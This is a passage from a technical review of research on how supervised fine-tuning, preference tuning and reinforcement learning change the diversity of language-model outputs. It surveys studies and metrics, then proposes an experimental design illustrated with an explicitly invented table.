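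*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning could also reduce variety because the model misses rare patterns in the tuning data and forgets what it learned in pretraining. Complete forgetting is hard to reconcile with the annotation results, since the tuned model could still write about the varied content its tags selected. But the annotated training may have protected the model's pretrained knowledge, so the experiment doesn't rule out some forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning.

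### The training objective

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the effect of the training objective on models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Each run started from the same 7-billion-parameter prover, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, and used about 10,000 solvable problems, with the same proof checker, response limit and number of training steps. The α-DPG method trains the model toward the starting model's distribution with the wrong proofs removed. The parameter α sets how the distance to that target is measured, from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1.

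The training signal for a proof depends on its target probability $p$ and the model's current probability $\pi$:

$$\left(\frac{p}{\pi}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1$$

with a cap of 10. A few examples show how α changes it:

| Proof | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Correct, at twice its target probability | −0.41 | −0.001 |
| Correct, at its target probability | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, at one eighth of its target probability | 3.76 | 0.002 |

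With α near 1, all correct proofs get almost the same signal, as in ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. With a low α, a correct proof that the model has started to produce too rarely gets a much stronger signal than one it already produces too often.

The evaluation drew 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out problems. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single proof is correct, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct proof among the 256. A model with an independent 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it within 256 attempts about 92% of the time, while a model that always repeats the same wrong proof would never solve it.

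Training at α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods tested and a better pass@1 than the starting model. At α = 0.995 and above, pass@1 matched the reinforcement learning methods, but pass@256 was lower than at α = 0.25. Ordinary GRPO had a much better pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model had overtaken it by pass@16. GRPO and α = 0.999 made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but they also left many hard problems without a single correct proof. At α = 0.25, this happened to only three problems. Models that used a wider range of lemmas in their proofs tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

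Because the data and the checker stayed the same, these results show that the objective can affect diversity by itself. Comparing values of α isolates the effect of the objective better than comparing α-DPG with GRPO, because α-DPG also used its own cap on the signal and a particular numerical precision. Even the runs with different α differed in more than α, because the cap mattered mainly at low values, where training is unstable without it. GRPO with a strong KL penalty also preserved coverage while improving pass@1, in contrast to what Kirk and colleagues found for summaries.

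The experiment doesn't show why the objective matters. Kruszewski and colleagues say a different divergence could change either the course of training or the best model that a limited network can reach, and they suggest raising α gradually during training to distinguish these explanations. The results also fit *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, whose proposed correction likewise gives more credit to successful outcomes that the model rarely produces.

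Kruszewski and colleagues also checked perplexity, but on only one problem. They had each model write 16 solutions, then computed the perplexity of those solutions under the model that wrote them (self-perplexity) and under the starting model. All the models' solutions were highly probable under the starting model, and the perplexities were very similar. This supports the view that training mostly selects from proofs the starting model could already write. But the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof all 16 times. To have even odds of doing that, a model must give the proof a probability of about 96%. Perplexity under the starting model therefore did not reveal a complete collapse in diversity. Neither perplexity score was computed on human text.

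### Training on many distributions

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether further training can preserve or restore variety when the training data includes many valid answers to the same task. The data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including people's survey answers, sets of interchangeable texts such as poems in one form, and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. Only the outputs count toward the loss. To predict the first output, the model has to spread its probability over everything the description allows, and to predict later outputs it has to adjust to the earlier ones.

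The researchers trained the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with Spectrum Tuning for one pass over the data, then compared the results with the base models and the developers' tuned versions. One test used 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program can check, such as naming a prime number or a car model. Given only a description of the task, the developers' tuned models gave valid answers more than 70% of the time but often repeated them, and for Gemma and Qwen only about 5% of the valid answers were distinct. The base models gave valid answers less than 20% of the time. The models with Spectrum Tuning did so more than 60% of the time, and about half of their valid answers were distinct. Out of 100 answers, they gave 32 to 41 different valid ones, compared with 6 to 24 for the better of the base and developer-tuned versions.

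The study also has some of the clearest evidence on human text for newer models. Sorensen and colleagues measured the loss on held-out text after showing the model earlier examples from the same source. For two of the sources, prompts that people sent to chatbots and opinions that people wrote on public questions, the average loss per text was:

| Model and text | Base | Developer's tuned version | Spectrum Tuning |
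|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, chatbot prompts | 69.4 | 117 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, opinions | 928 | 1,070 | 930 |
| Qwen3 14B, chatbot prompts | 68.2 | 97.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, opinions | 949 | 1,070 | 948 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chatbot prompts | 72.0 | 77.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 944 | 991 | 943 |

Gemma's 69% increase in loss on chatbot prompts would raise a perplexity of 10 to nearly 50, because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. Across all the free-text data, the developers' tuned versions had a higher loss than their base models in 117 of 144 comparisons and a lower loss in two. An unsuitable prompt format is unlikely to explain this, since Sorensen and colleagues tried three formats for each tuned model and reported the best. After Spectrum Tuning, the loss stayed close to the base model's, so further training on outputs doesn't have to make a model worse at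 predicting what people write.

The models' answer probabilities show a similar pattern. Sorensen and colleagues compared them with target distributions, such as the spread of people's answers to opinion questions, for three models on seven datasets. In their figures, the developers' tuned versions were further from the target than the base models in every comparison except one. Llama's tuned version was closer on a test about drawing items from an urn, although the researchers write that the tuned versions were further away on every task. Spectrum Tuning was closer to the target than the base model in 10 of the 21 comparisons, about equal in 10 and further away in one.

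The training worked almost as well when it started from the developers' tuned versions instead of the base models. It reduced the average distance to the target distributions from 0.228 to 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the base models. Loss on free text fell from 30% above that of the main Spectrum models to 5% above it. The narrowing caused by ordinary post-training is therefore largely reversible, at least on tasks like these. Li and colleagues found that more next-token training did not close the gap for the Llama 2 models they tested, but they used different data.

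Spectrum Tuning supports the explanation based on training data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The developers' versions were trained for longer, in several stages and with different objectives, while Spectrum Tuning used a single supervised stage and a new format. The format alone doesn't explain the gains, because base models did worse with the Spectrum prompt than with an ordinary one until they were trained on the data.

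The models also didn't become good assistants. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to general requests, Gemma scored 5.9 after Spectrum Tuning and 53.8 in its developer's version. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the scores were 0.41 and 0.81. People also judged answers to open-ended chat prompts from NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat. On NoveltyBench, the Spectrum version of Gemma gave more distinct valid answers than either the base model or the developer's version. On Infinity-Chat, it did no better than the base model, often because it ignored requirements such as a five-word limit. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether one model can produce this range of valid answers and also perform well in chat.

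## Studies that adjust diversity for quality and content

A base model's responses can differ because some of them fail to do the task. In the Spectrum Tuning tests, base models gave valid answers less than 20% of the time. If tuning mainly removes the failures, measured diversity falls even though users lose nothing they wanted. Several studies test this possibility by filtering responses for quality, weighting them by quality, or comparing the information they contain. The results depend on the task and on whether researchers count the good answers or measure how much they differ.

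### Several answers combined into one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat on two sets of open-ended questions. ConflictingQA has 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, and LIMA-OE has 50 broader requests for information, suggestions or advice. Each model answered every question five times. To measure similarity, Lake and colleagues divided the number of word stems that two answers share by the number that occur in either. They also tested the base model with a prompt containing general instructions and three example answers:

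| Questions and model | Helpfulness (1–5) | Words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA, base | 2.21 | 37 | 0.17 |
| ConflictingQA, base with examples | 4.00 | 203 | 0.23 |
| ConflictingQA, Chat | 4.78 | 412 | 0.36 |
| LIMA-OE, base | 3.08 | 149 | 0.11 |
| LIMA-OE, base with examples | 4.34 | 261 | 0.24 |
| LIMA-OE, Chat | 4.94 | 552 | 0.34 |

The examples closed about a third of the similarity gap on ConflictingQA and more than half on LIMA-OE, without changing the weights. Much of the base model's extra variety therefore disappears once the prompt makes clear what kind of answer to write. Length may also explain part of the gap, since long answers on one topic tend to share more of their vocabulary.

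To find out whether tuning had removed anything useful, Lake and colleagues looked for information in the base model's answers that was missing from Chat's. GPT-4 rated how fully a Chat answer covered each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. The base answers that Chat covered least were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly contained information that Chat also gave. A second test, based on shared words, gave the same result but is weaker, because the overlap can be low even when nothing is missing. For example, if all 40 different words in a short answer occur among the 200 in a longer one, the overlap is only 20%.

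On ConflictingQA, the base model usually answered yes or no, while Chat usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different samples give different views, to Overton pluralism, where one response covers several reasonable views. Someone who asks a factual or practical question once may well learn more from the longer answer than from any single base response. But one response cannot combine ten jokes, ten character names or ten stories. An answer that presents both sides also does not show how common each view is.

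Lake and colleagues then tried to get Chat-like answers from the base model. Their most successful prompts included Chat's answers to similar questions and a summary of Chat's answer to the question itself. With these prompts, the closest of five base-model answers had a similarity to Chat's answer of 0.33 on LIMA-OE and 0.31 on ConflictingQA. Two Chat answers had an average similarity to each other of 0.34 on LIMA-OE and 0.36 on ConflictingQA. The comparison favors the base model because it uses the best of five attempts and the prompt supplies much of the content. It shows that the base model can write Chat-like answers, but not that it would produce the same content without help.

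### Effective semantic diversity

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose counting only the different responses that are good enough to use. For $K$ responses to one prompt, their effective semantic diversity is

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left|\{S(y_k):V(y_k)=1\}\right|}{K}$$

where $V(y)$ is 1 if a response is valid and $S(y)$ is its meaning. They began with computer programs, because running a program settles both. They adapted 108 competition problems by keeping the description of the input and removing the goal, so that a model could write any function that processes, say, lists of four numbers. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all the test inputs, however different their code looks.

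With this measure, total diversity can fall while the number of different valid answers rises. Suppose two models each give ten responses:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 2, both different | 9: one answer six times and three others once each |
| Invalid responses | 8, all different | 1 |
| Share of all pairs that differ | 100% | 67% |
| Different valid responses | 2 | 4 |
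| Effective semantic diversity | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of valid pairs that differ | 100% | 58% |

The tuned model repeats itself more, both overall and among its valid responses, but ten of its responses include twice as many different valid ones as ten from the untuned model.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, using 32 programs per task. Tuned models had higher effective semantic diversity than their base models, although their embedding diversity was usually lower. Among valid programs only, preference-tuned models repeated the same behavior more often than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The preference-tuned models still scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran.

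The advantage depends on the number of samples. In the example, the base model needs about five attempts per valid answer. With 100 attempts it would have about 20 valid answers, and if those kept differing, it could overtake a tuned model that kept producing the same four. $D_{\text{eff}}$ therefore suits a fixed budget, such as 32 ideas for a person to read. It is less informative when samples take little compute and a program can discard the failures.

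Even a function that ignores the problem and returns its first input counts as valid, so the score measures how many working behaviors a model produces, whether or not they are useful.

To compare sets of different sizes, Shypula and colleagues use the share of pairs that differ. Their general definition counts a valid and an invalid response as different, which is harmless when they apply it only to valid programs. If it were applied to all responses, a set of 32 identical working programs would score 0, but a set of 16 identical working programs and 16 that crash would score 0.52.

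For stories, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate both the quality of each response and the similarity of each pair, on scales from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

$$V(y_i)\,V(y_j)\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{Sim}(y_i,y_j)\bigr)$$

These are the results for versions of Llama 3.1 8B without examples in the prompt, with all scores multiplied by 100:

| Version | Average quality | Diversity ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
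|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Tulu 3, final | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |
| Meta's tuned version | 37 | 48 | 6.0 |

Quality is a factor twice in each pair's score, so raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the score by nine. This increase outweighs the large drop in diversity from the base model to the final Tulu 3 model.

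Across all sizes and prompt formats, Tulu models had higher effective diversity in stories than their base models in 30 of 33 comparisons, but Meta's own tuned models had lower effective diversity than theirs in 10 of 12. So tuning does not always raise effective diversity in stories. The story results also give little support to the claim that preference tuning improves on supervised fine-tuning. The paper reports a large increase based on its significance tests, but in its table of raw scores, DPO or reinforcement learning raised effective diversity in only 10 of 21 comparisons.

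### Diversity among correct answers

A count of valid answers cannot show whether tuning narrowed the good answers themselves. For that, Karouzos and colleagues compared the embedding diversity of all 16 responses with that of the correct responses alone. They used six tasks on which a program can check the answer, and calculated how much of the drop after tuning remained among correct responses:

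| Task | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

A share of 83% means that for every 0.10 drop in overall diversity, diversity among correct responses fell by 0.083. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both sides of the argument are partly right, to degrees that vary by task. On IFEval, most of the loss occurred because the range of acceptable answers narrowed, while on HumanEval nearly all of it occurred because failures were removed. The large drops they reported across the stages of Olmo 3 therefore combine both effects.

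The 83% may be too high because IFEval checks only formal requirements, so a base model's irrelevant or incoherent response counts as correct if it meets the required format. The HumanEval figure may be too low because it comes from embeddings designed for ordinary sentences. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs and found an average distance of 0.53 for the Think model on HumanEval and 0.89 for base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. The difference suggests considerable narrowing, but the two figures come from different tests.

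The comparison also requires at least two correct responses per problem. A base model meets this requirement on fewer hard problems than a tuned model does, so the two averages may cover different problems. Averaging only over problems that both models solved at least twice would remove this difference.

Diversity among correct answers matters most to people who draw many samples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting (taking the most common of 16 answers) raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points. It raised the Think model's by only 0.4, but that model was already 93% accurate and had little room to improve. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning make a fairer comparison, because both were about 49% accurate on algebra problems. Voting raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. The RL-Zero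 model's correct solutions were also about twice as diverse.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to diversity among correct solutions, but voting depends more directly on how the wrong answers are distributed. All correct solutions to an algebra problem end in the same answer, so varied working does not add votes. Voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered and the right one is still the most common. If a model makes the same mistake every time, more samples cannot help. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

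Taking more samples can also reverse the ranking of two models. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt and Instruct 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. Someone who can test each program might therefore prefer Instruct, even though it is less reliable on a single attempt.

No program can filter out wrong answers to questions about contested values. On PRISM, a set of such questions, the final Think model's responses still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the final Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of views or inconsistency. For these questions, researchers need to identify which positions the responses take, as Lake and colleagues did with the categories yes, no and both, because neither embedding distance nor a quality filter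 can show that a particular view has disappeared.

### Longer answers and total entropy

Tuned models often write longer answers, which gives them more room to vary. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that measures of uncertainty per token overlook this. They add up the entropy at every step of a response, including the uncertainty about whether to stop, and average the sum over responses. This total, which they call canopy entropy, equals the uncertainty about the length $L$ of a response plus the uncertainty about its text $y$ once the length is known:

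$$H_{\text{canopy}}=H(L\mid x)+H(y\mid L,x)$$

They drew 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task from three pairs of base and tuned models. Entropy per token fell after tuning in all three pairs on all four tasks, in line with the earlier branching-factor results. Total entropy also fell on mathematics, coding and sentence completion, but the results for stories were mixed. Dividing total entropy by entropy per token gives the average length:

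| Model, story writing | Entropy per token, base → tuned (nats) | Average length, base → tuned (tokens) | Total entropy, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.27 → 0.82 | 350 → 551 | 445 → 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.00 → 1.08 | 660 → 438 | 1,320 → 471 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.08 → 0.80 | 333 → 1,118 | 692 → 892 |

The change for Qwen3 is within the margin of error. Gemma's total entropy rose by 29% because its stories became more than three times as long, which outweighed the drop in entropy per token. This doesn't mean that Gemma told a wider range of stories, because total entropy, like the branching factor, counts changes of wording. Longer stories can have more total entropy than shorter ones even if the plot is the same in every sample.

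Cheng and colleagues also tested whether longer responses to a prompt had higher or lower entropy per token than shorter ones. In most base models, longer responses had lower entropy per token, as they would if many of them became repetitive. Tuning raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Qwen3 on coding, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61. The extra length of a tuned model's responses is therefore less likely to be empty repetition, which supports Lake and colleagues' argument that longer answers can contain more information.

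Cheng and colleagues then regressed embedding diversity on entropy per token, controlling for length and task. The slope was nearly three times as steep for tuned models (2.01 against 0.69), so a given increase in token uncertainty went with a larger increase in differences of meaning. They interpret this as a more efficient use of uncertainty. In the same regression, however, tuned models were less diverse than base models at an average level of entropy, so the steeper slope does not mean greater diversity. The approach is useful for checking whether extra length adds content but, as they acknowledge, it does not measure whether that content is true or useful.

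### Originality against the training data

A response can also be new compared with everything the model read in training. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, measure this as the share $o$ of word sequences in a response that never occur in the model's training data. Because nonsense would score well, they combine originality with a quality score $q$ from GPT-4o, using the harmonic mean:

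$$\text{novelty}=\frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. A response with quality 0.9 and originality 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

This requires searchable training data, so Padmakumar and colleagues used open models. The first-generation OLMo 7B and its instruction-tuned version provided the only comparison of a base and a tuned model. Both measures rose after tuning on all three tasks:

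| Task | Quality, base → tuned | Share of new five-word sequences, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Completing children's stories | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.37 → 0.42 |
| Writing a line of poetry | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.71 |
| Solving problems with everyday objects | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.52 → 0.56 |

Raising the base model's temperature also increased originality, but beyond a certain point the loss of quality outweighed it. Tuning improved both at once.

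As in the unigram novelty study, each model gave only one response per prompt, so diversity among responses to the same prompt could still have fallen. The measure suits concerns about copying and memorization, but one pair of models is weak evidence even there. Padmakumar and colleagues note that Lu and colleagues found instead that originality fell after RLHF. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues compared the responses with a large collection of internet text instead of each model's own training data.

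### Stories that start from different openings

Model outputs may be alike partly because every sample starts from the same short prompt, whereas people bring different experiences to a story premise. Ghods, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing* with four tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models' stories were more alike than human stories written from the same short premises, which came from an online forum. When each sample instead continued the first half of a different human story, embedding similarity no longer distinguished the models' stories from human ones. Results were similar when the models were given 30% or 70% of each story.

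The study was a class project, and its authors call it provocative and consider the results better evidence of flaws in similarity measures than of homogenization. One such flaw is that their embedding models process at most 256 or 512 tokens, while the human stories had 500 to 2,000 words, so the models could miss differences late in a story. A simple sentiment score still showed that the models' stories were more positive than the human ones, about 30% of which were negative in tone, whether or not the models' stories had a human opening.

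The change of task also matters because continuing 100 different stories measures diversity across prompts, and the varied openings supply much of that diversity. The study also compares tuned models with people rather than with base models. In *Mind the Gap*, tuned models given 20-token human openings were still less diverse than base models, though longer openings might have closed more of that gap.

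Varied input can produce varied output from a tuned model. For example, a user who supplies 50 different character sketches may get 50 quite different stories. This doesn't help a user who wants the model to come up with the sketches.

### Quality judges that prefer typical text

Every quality adjustment depends on who or what judges the responses. For open-ended writing, the judge is usually another language model, which may prefer conventional text, much as annotators favor typical responses. Padmakumar and colleagues found correlations of only 0.53 to 0.62 between GPT-4o's quality scores and people's. They also cite evidence that language models rate creativity differently from experts, so they measured originality by searching the training data directly.

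This kind of bias can change which model scores higher. Suppose Model A writes only conventional stories, and any two of them differ by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Model B writes conventional and unusual stories equally often, and its stories differ by 0.5 on average. If every story deserves a quality score of 0.9 and the judge gives it that score, the story formula of Shypula and colleagues gives A a score of 0.20 and B a score of 0.41. If the judge instead gives the unusual stories only 0.3, B's average quality falls to 0.6 and its score drops to about 0.18, below A's.

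The bias would favor tuned models if their training rewarded the same qualities the judge looks for. It could affect Shypula and colleagues' story results more than their programming results, where a computer decides what is valid. Karouzos and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 mini preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. A margin that large probably reflects real improvement, since base models often fail to write a coherent story. The margin is weaker evidence that the unusual stories lost in tuning were bad, and Karouzos and colleagues treat these ratings only as supplementary evidence.

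Using a pass mark for basic coherence and relevance reduces the problem. An unusual story that passes counts as much as a conventional one, whereas weighting by the full quality score penalizes it again in every pair that includes it. The pass mark has to be low enough that people would agree that the rejected responses fail, and people should review a sample of those responses because they may include good but unusual writing.

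## How to measure the trade-off in one experiment

Most of the studies so far measured either likelihood or samples, with different models, prompts and settings. A researcher with access to the weights can measure both on the same models:

1. Choose a base model and as many of its own tuned checkpoints as the developer has released.
2. Collect recent human text, human-written responses to the prompts in step 4, and human-written answers to ordinary instructions.
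3. Score all of this text with every model, once as plain text and once inside the chat template, and report bits per byte.
4. Choose at least 100 open-ended prompts and draw ten responses to each at several temperatures, such as 0.7, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. Give every model the same completion prompt, and test the tuned models again with their template.
5. Judge whether each full response passes a basic test of coherence and relevance. Then cut all responses to the same number of words.
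6. For each prompt, compute plain and pooled unigram novelty, embedding diversity among all responses, and embedding diversity among those that pass. Compute self-perplexity from uncut samples drawn at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff.
7. Average over prompts, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling prompts.

The numbers in step 4 are a reasonable minimum for a small study.

### Scoring human text in bits per byte

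Suppose two models each need 1,000 bits to encode the same 1,000-byte document, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their perplexities are 16 and 32, although they predict the document equally well. Bits per byte removes this difference by dividing the total surprise by the number of bytes $B$ that the text occupies in UTF-8, the standard text encoding:

$$\text{bits per byte}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=\frac{N}{B}\log_2\mathrm{PPL}$$

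Both models score 1. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists this measure and perplexity per word as ways to compare models with different tokenizers. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies it to 18,523 held-out documents from the development of Olmo 3.

A base model and its tuned version normally produce the same number of tokens per byte, so bits per byte and perplexity rank them identically. Across model families, bits per byte also depends on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best, and two released tokenizers with about 200,000 tokens each differ by 0.88 bits per byte. Small differences between families therefore mean little, and each tuned model should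 first be compared with its own base model.

Results for different languages also belong in separate rows. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one, so the same content can have very different byte lengths.

The models cannot have memorized text written after their training cutoff, but some of it may come from chatbots, which would favor the tuned model. *Mind the Gap* used stories that people posted before chatbots became common. Recent text from known human authors, such as speech transcripts or commissioned writing, avoids both problems.

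To score a document inside the template, the experimenter puts it in the assistant's turn after a short request to continue the article. The score counts only the surprise and the bytes of the document, not those of the request or the markers. The base model can receive the same request as plain text.

### Drawing comparable samples

The order in which software applies temperature and nucleus sampling affects which tokens it can sample. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, with $p=0.9$. At a temperature of 1, the nucleus contains the first two. At a temperature of 2, those two add up to only 85%, so software that applies temperature first also includes the third. If the software chooses the nucleus first, it excludes the third token at every temperature.

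*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that inference software applies temperature before the token cutoff by default. Across 133 combinations of sampler and temperature, the typical number of tokens allowed at each step had a rank correlation of −0.77 with judged quality. Anyone running a temperature sweep therefore needs to state the order or omit the cutoff.

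Cutting every response to its first 100 words removes most of the effect of length, but some responses will be shorter than that. It is better to report how many fall short, exclude the same prompts for both models, and repeat the analysis at 50 words. Resampling until every response is long enough would change the distribution under study.

Exact duplicates should stay in the data. Suppose a model gives one reply five times and three unrelated replies once each. The Vendi score is 2.9 with all eight replies, but 4 if the researcher removes duplicates first.

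The unit for calculating uncertainty is the prompt, not the response. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but those pairs share the same ten texts, so treating 4,500 pairs from 100 prompts as independent would make the result look far too precise. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap, which draws 500 inputs with replacement from the original 500, recalculates the difference between two methods, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval. For human text, the same calculation should resample whole documents.

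### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe 100 prompts with ten 100-word responses each, and both models use a completion prompt.

| Invented data | Base, $T=0.7$ | Base, $T=1$ | Tuned, $T=1$ | Tuned, $T=1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent human text, plain (bits per byte) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Recent human text, in template (bits per byte) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
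| Self-perplexity | – | 9.0 | 2.5 | – |
| Plain unigram novelty (every word) | 62% | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Different new words in one response | 30 | 42 | 58 | 66 |
| Pooled new words in ten responses | 200 | 290 | 240 | 330 |
| Embedding diversity, all responses | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Responses that pass the quality test | 50% | 40% | 92% | 50% |
| Embedding diversity, passing responses | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

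Tuning adds 0.15 bits per byte on plain human text, which raises perplexity from about 17 to 26 at 4.5 bytes per token. Inside the template, the increase is 0.11 bits per byte, so the missing template explains only a small part of the increase on plain text.

At a temperature of 1, the tuned model copies less from the prompt and uses more new words per response than the base model. But its ten responses together contain fewer distinct new words, because they share more vocabulary. The base model's responses contain 420 new words when each response is counted separately, and 290 (69%) when words repeated across responses are counted once. For the tuned model, the counts are 580 and 240 (41%).

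Embedding diversity falls by 0.23 among all responses and by 0.15 among those that pass, so about two thirds of the drop remains when failing responses are excluded.

The outer columns compare the models at equal quality, since half of the responses pass in each. The base model is still more diverse, at 0.33 versus 0.24. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 across the 100 prompts, its standard error is 0.02 and the 95% interval is about 0.05 to 0.13. The higher temperature gave the tuned model the most pooled new words in the table but added little diversity among good responses.

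### Patterns that separate the causes

No single row of such a table identifies what changed, but the combination often does:

| Cause | Unigram novelty | Embedding diversity | Quality | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from the prompt | Plain and pooled both low | Often low | Low, unless the judge rewards the copied text | No particular change |
| Incoherence | High for random words, low pooled count for loops | Often high, but much lower among passing responses | Low | No particular change |
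| Narrowing | Plain can rise while responses share more new words | Low, even among passing responses | Unchanged or higher | Often harder to predict |
| Change of style | May change, with little change in sharing | Little change | Little change | Harder in the old style, easier in the new one |

Including human-written answers to instructions makes it possible to detect the case in the last row. If a model predicts news text worse after tuning but predicts these answers better, and its samples are as varied as before, the simplest explanation is that tuning changed its style.

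*BARE* provides a real example of copying that a quality score failed to detect. The paper measures quality by how often GPT-4o fails to pick out a generated item placed among three real ones. On coding questions, the base model copied phrases from the examples in its prompt. Its outputs were more similar to one another than the tuned model's (average similarity of 0.47 against 0.39), but the copied phrases made them look more realistic. Measuring novelty against the examples would have shown the copying directly.

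### A partial version with real models

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* comes close to the first half of this design. The models wrote the next message of a human participant in a conversation, with eight attempts per conversation. The paper reports perplexity on the person's actual message, self-perplexity on one randomly chosen attempt, and the Vendi score of the attempts. These are four of the model pairs on 1,024 Reddit conversations, with the base model before each arrow and its tuned version after it:

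| Model | Human-text perplexity | Self-perplexity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 | 6.4 → 4.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 6.2 → 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 | 6.4 → 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 | 6.3 → 3.3 |

After tuning, human-text perplexity rose and the Vendi score fell in all 30 combinations of six pairs and five collections of conversations. Self-perplexity fell in every combination except Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. There, self-perplexity rose from 8.2 to 9.5 while the Vendi score fell from 6.1 to 4.8. A model's replies can therefore become more alike even as the probability it assigns to their words falls.

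The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. The base models received plain text, while the tuned models were told to imitate the user, so the prompt may account for some of the difference. Removing exact duplicates before measuring diversity probably made the narrowing look smaller than it was, and the results have no confidence intervals.

### Plotting diversity against quality

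Comparing the models at a single temperature usually shows that the base model is more diverse and the tuned model's output is better, but not whether either could match the other with different settings. A temperature sweep produces a curve for each model, with quality on the horizontal axis and diversity on the vertical axis. If one model's curve lies above the other's, that model is more diverse at every level of quality in the range. If the curves cross, the choice of model depends on how much quality the user needs.

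Temperature sweeps also show when a method has only the same effect as lowering the temperature, so *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) includes a sweep for each method it compares. Sorensen and colleagues used a sweep to check that Spectrum Tuning's advantage did not come from a favorable temperature. With each model at its best temperature, Spectrum Tuning still produced the highest number of distinct valid answers in eight of nine settings.

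Curves are comparable only where they overlap. *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) limits its comparison to the entropy range that both methods reach and does not extend either curve beyond its measured points. In the invented table, a comparison at 92% quality would require base-model samples that reach that level, perhaps by adding examples to the prompt.

Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it. *Control the Temperature* (2025) does this with 25 responses per prompt and counts diversity only among correct answers. The area depends on the range of temperatures and can hide a crossing between two curves, so it should accompany the plot. The choice of diversity measure also matters. Chen and colleagues swept temperature for three models and four datasets and found no method that was best on every measure.

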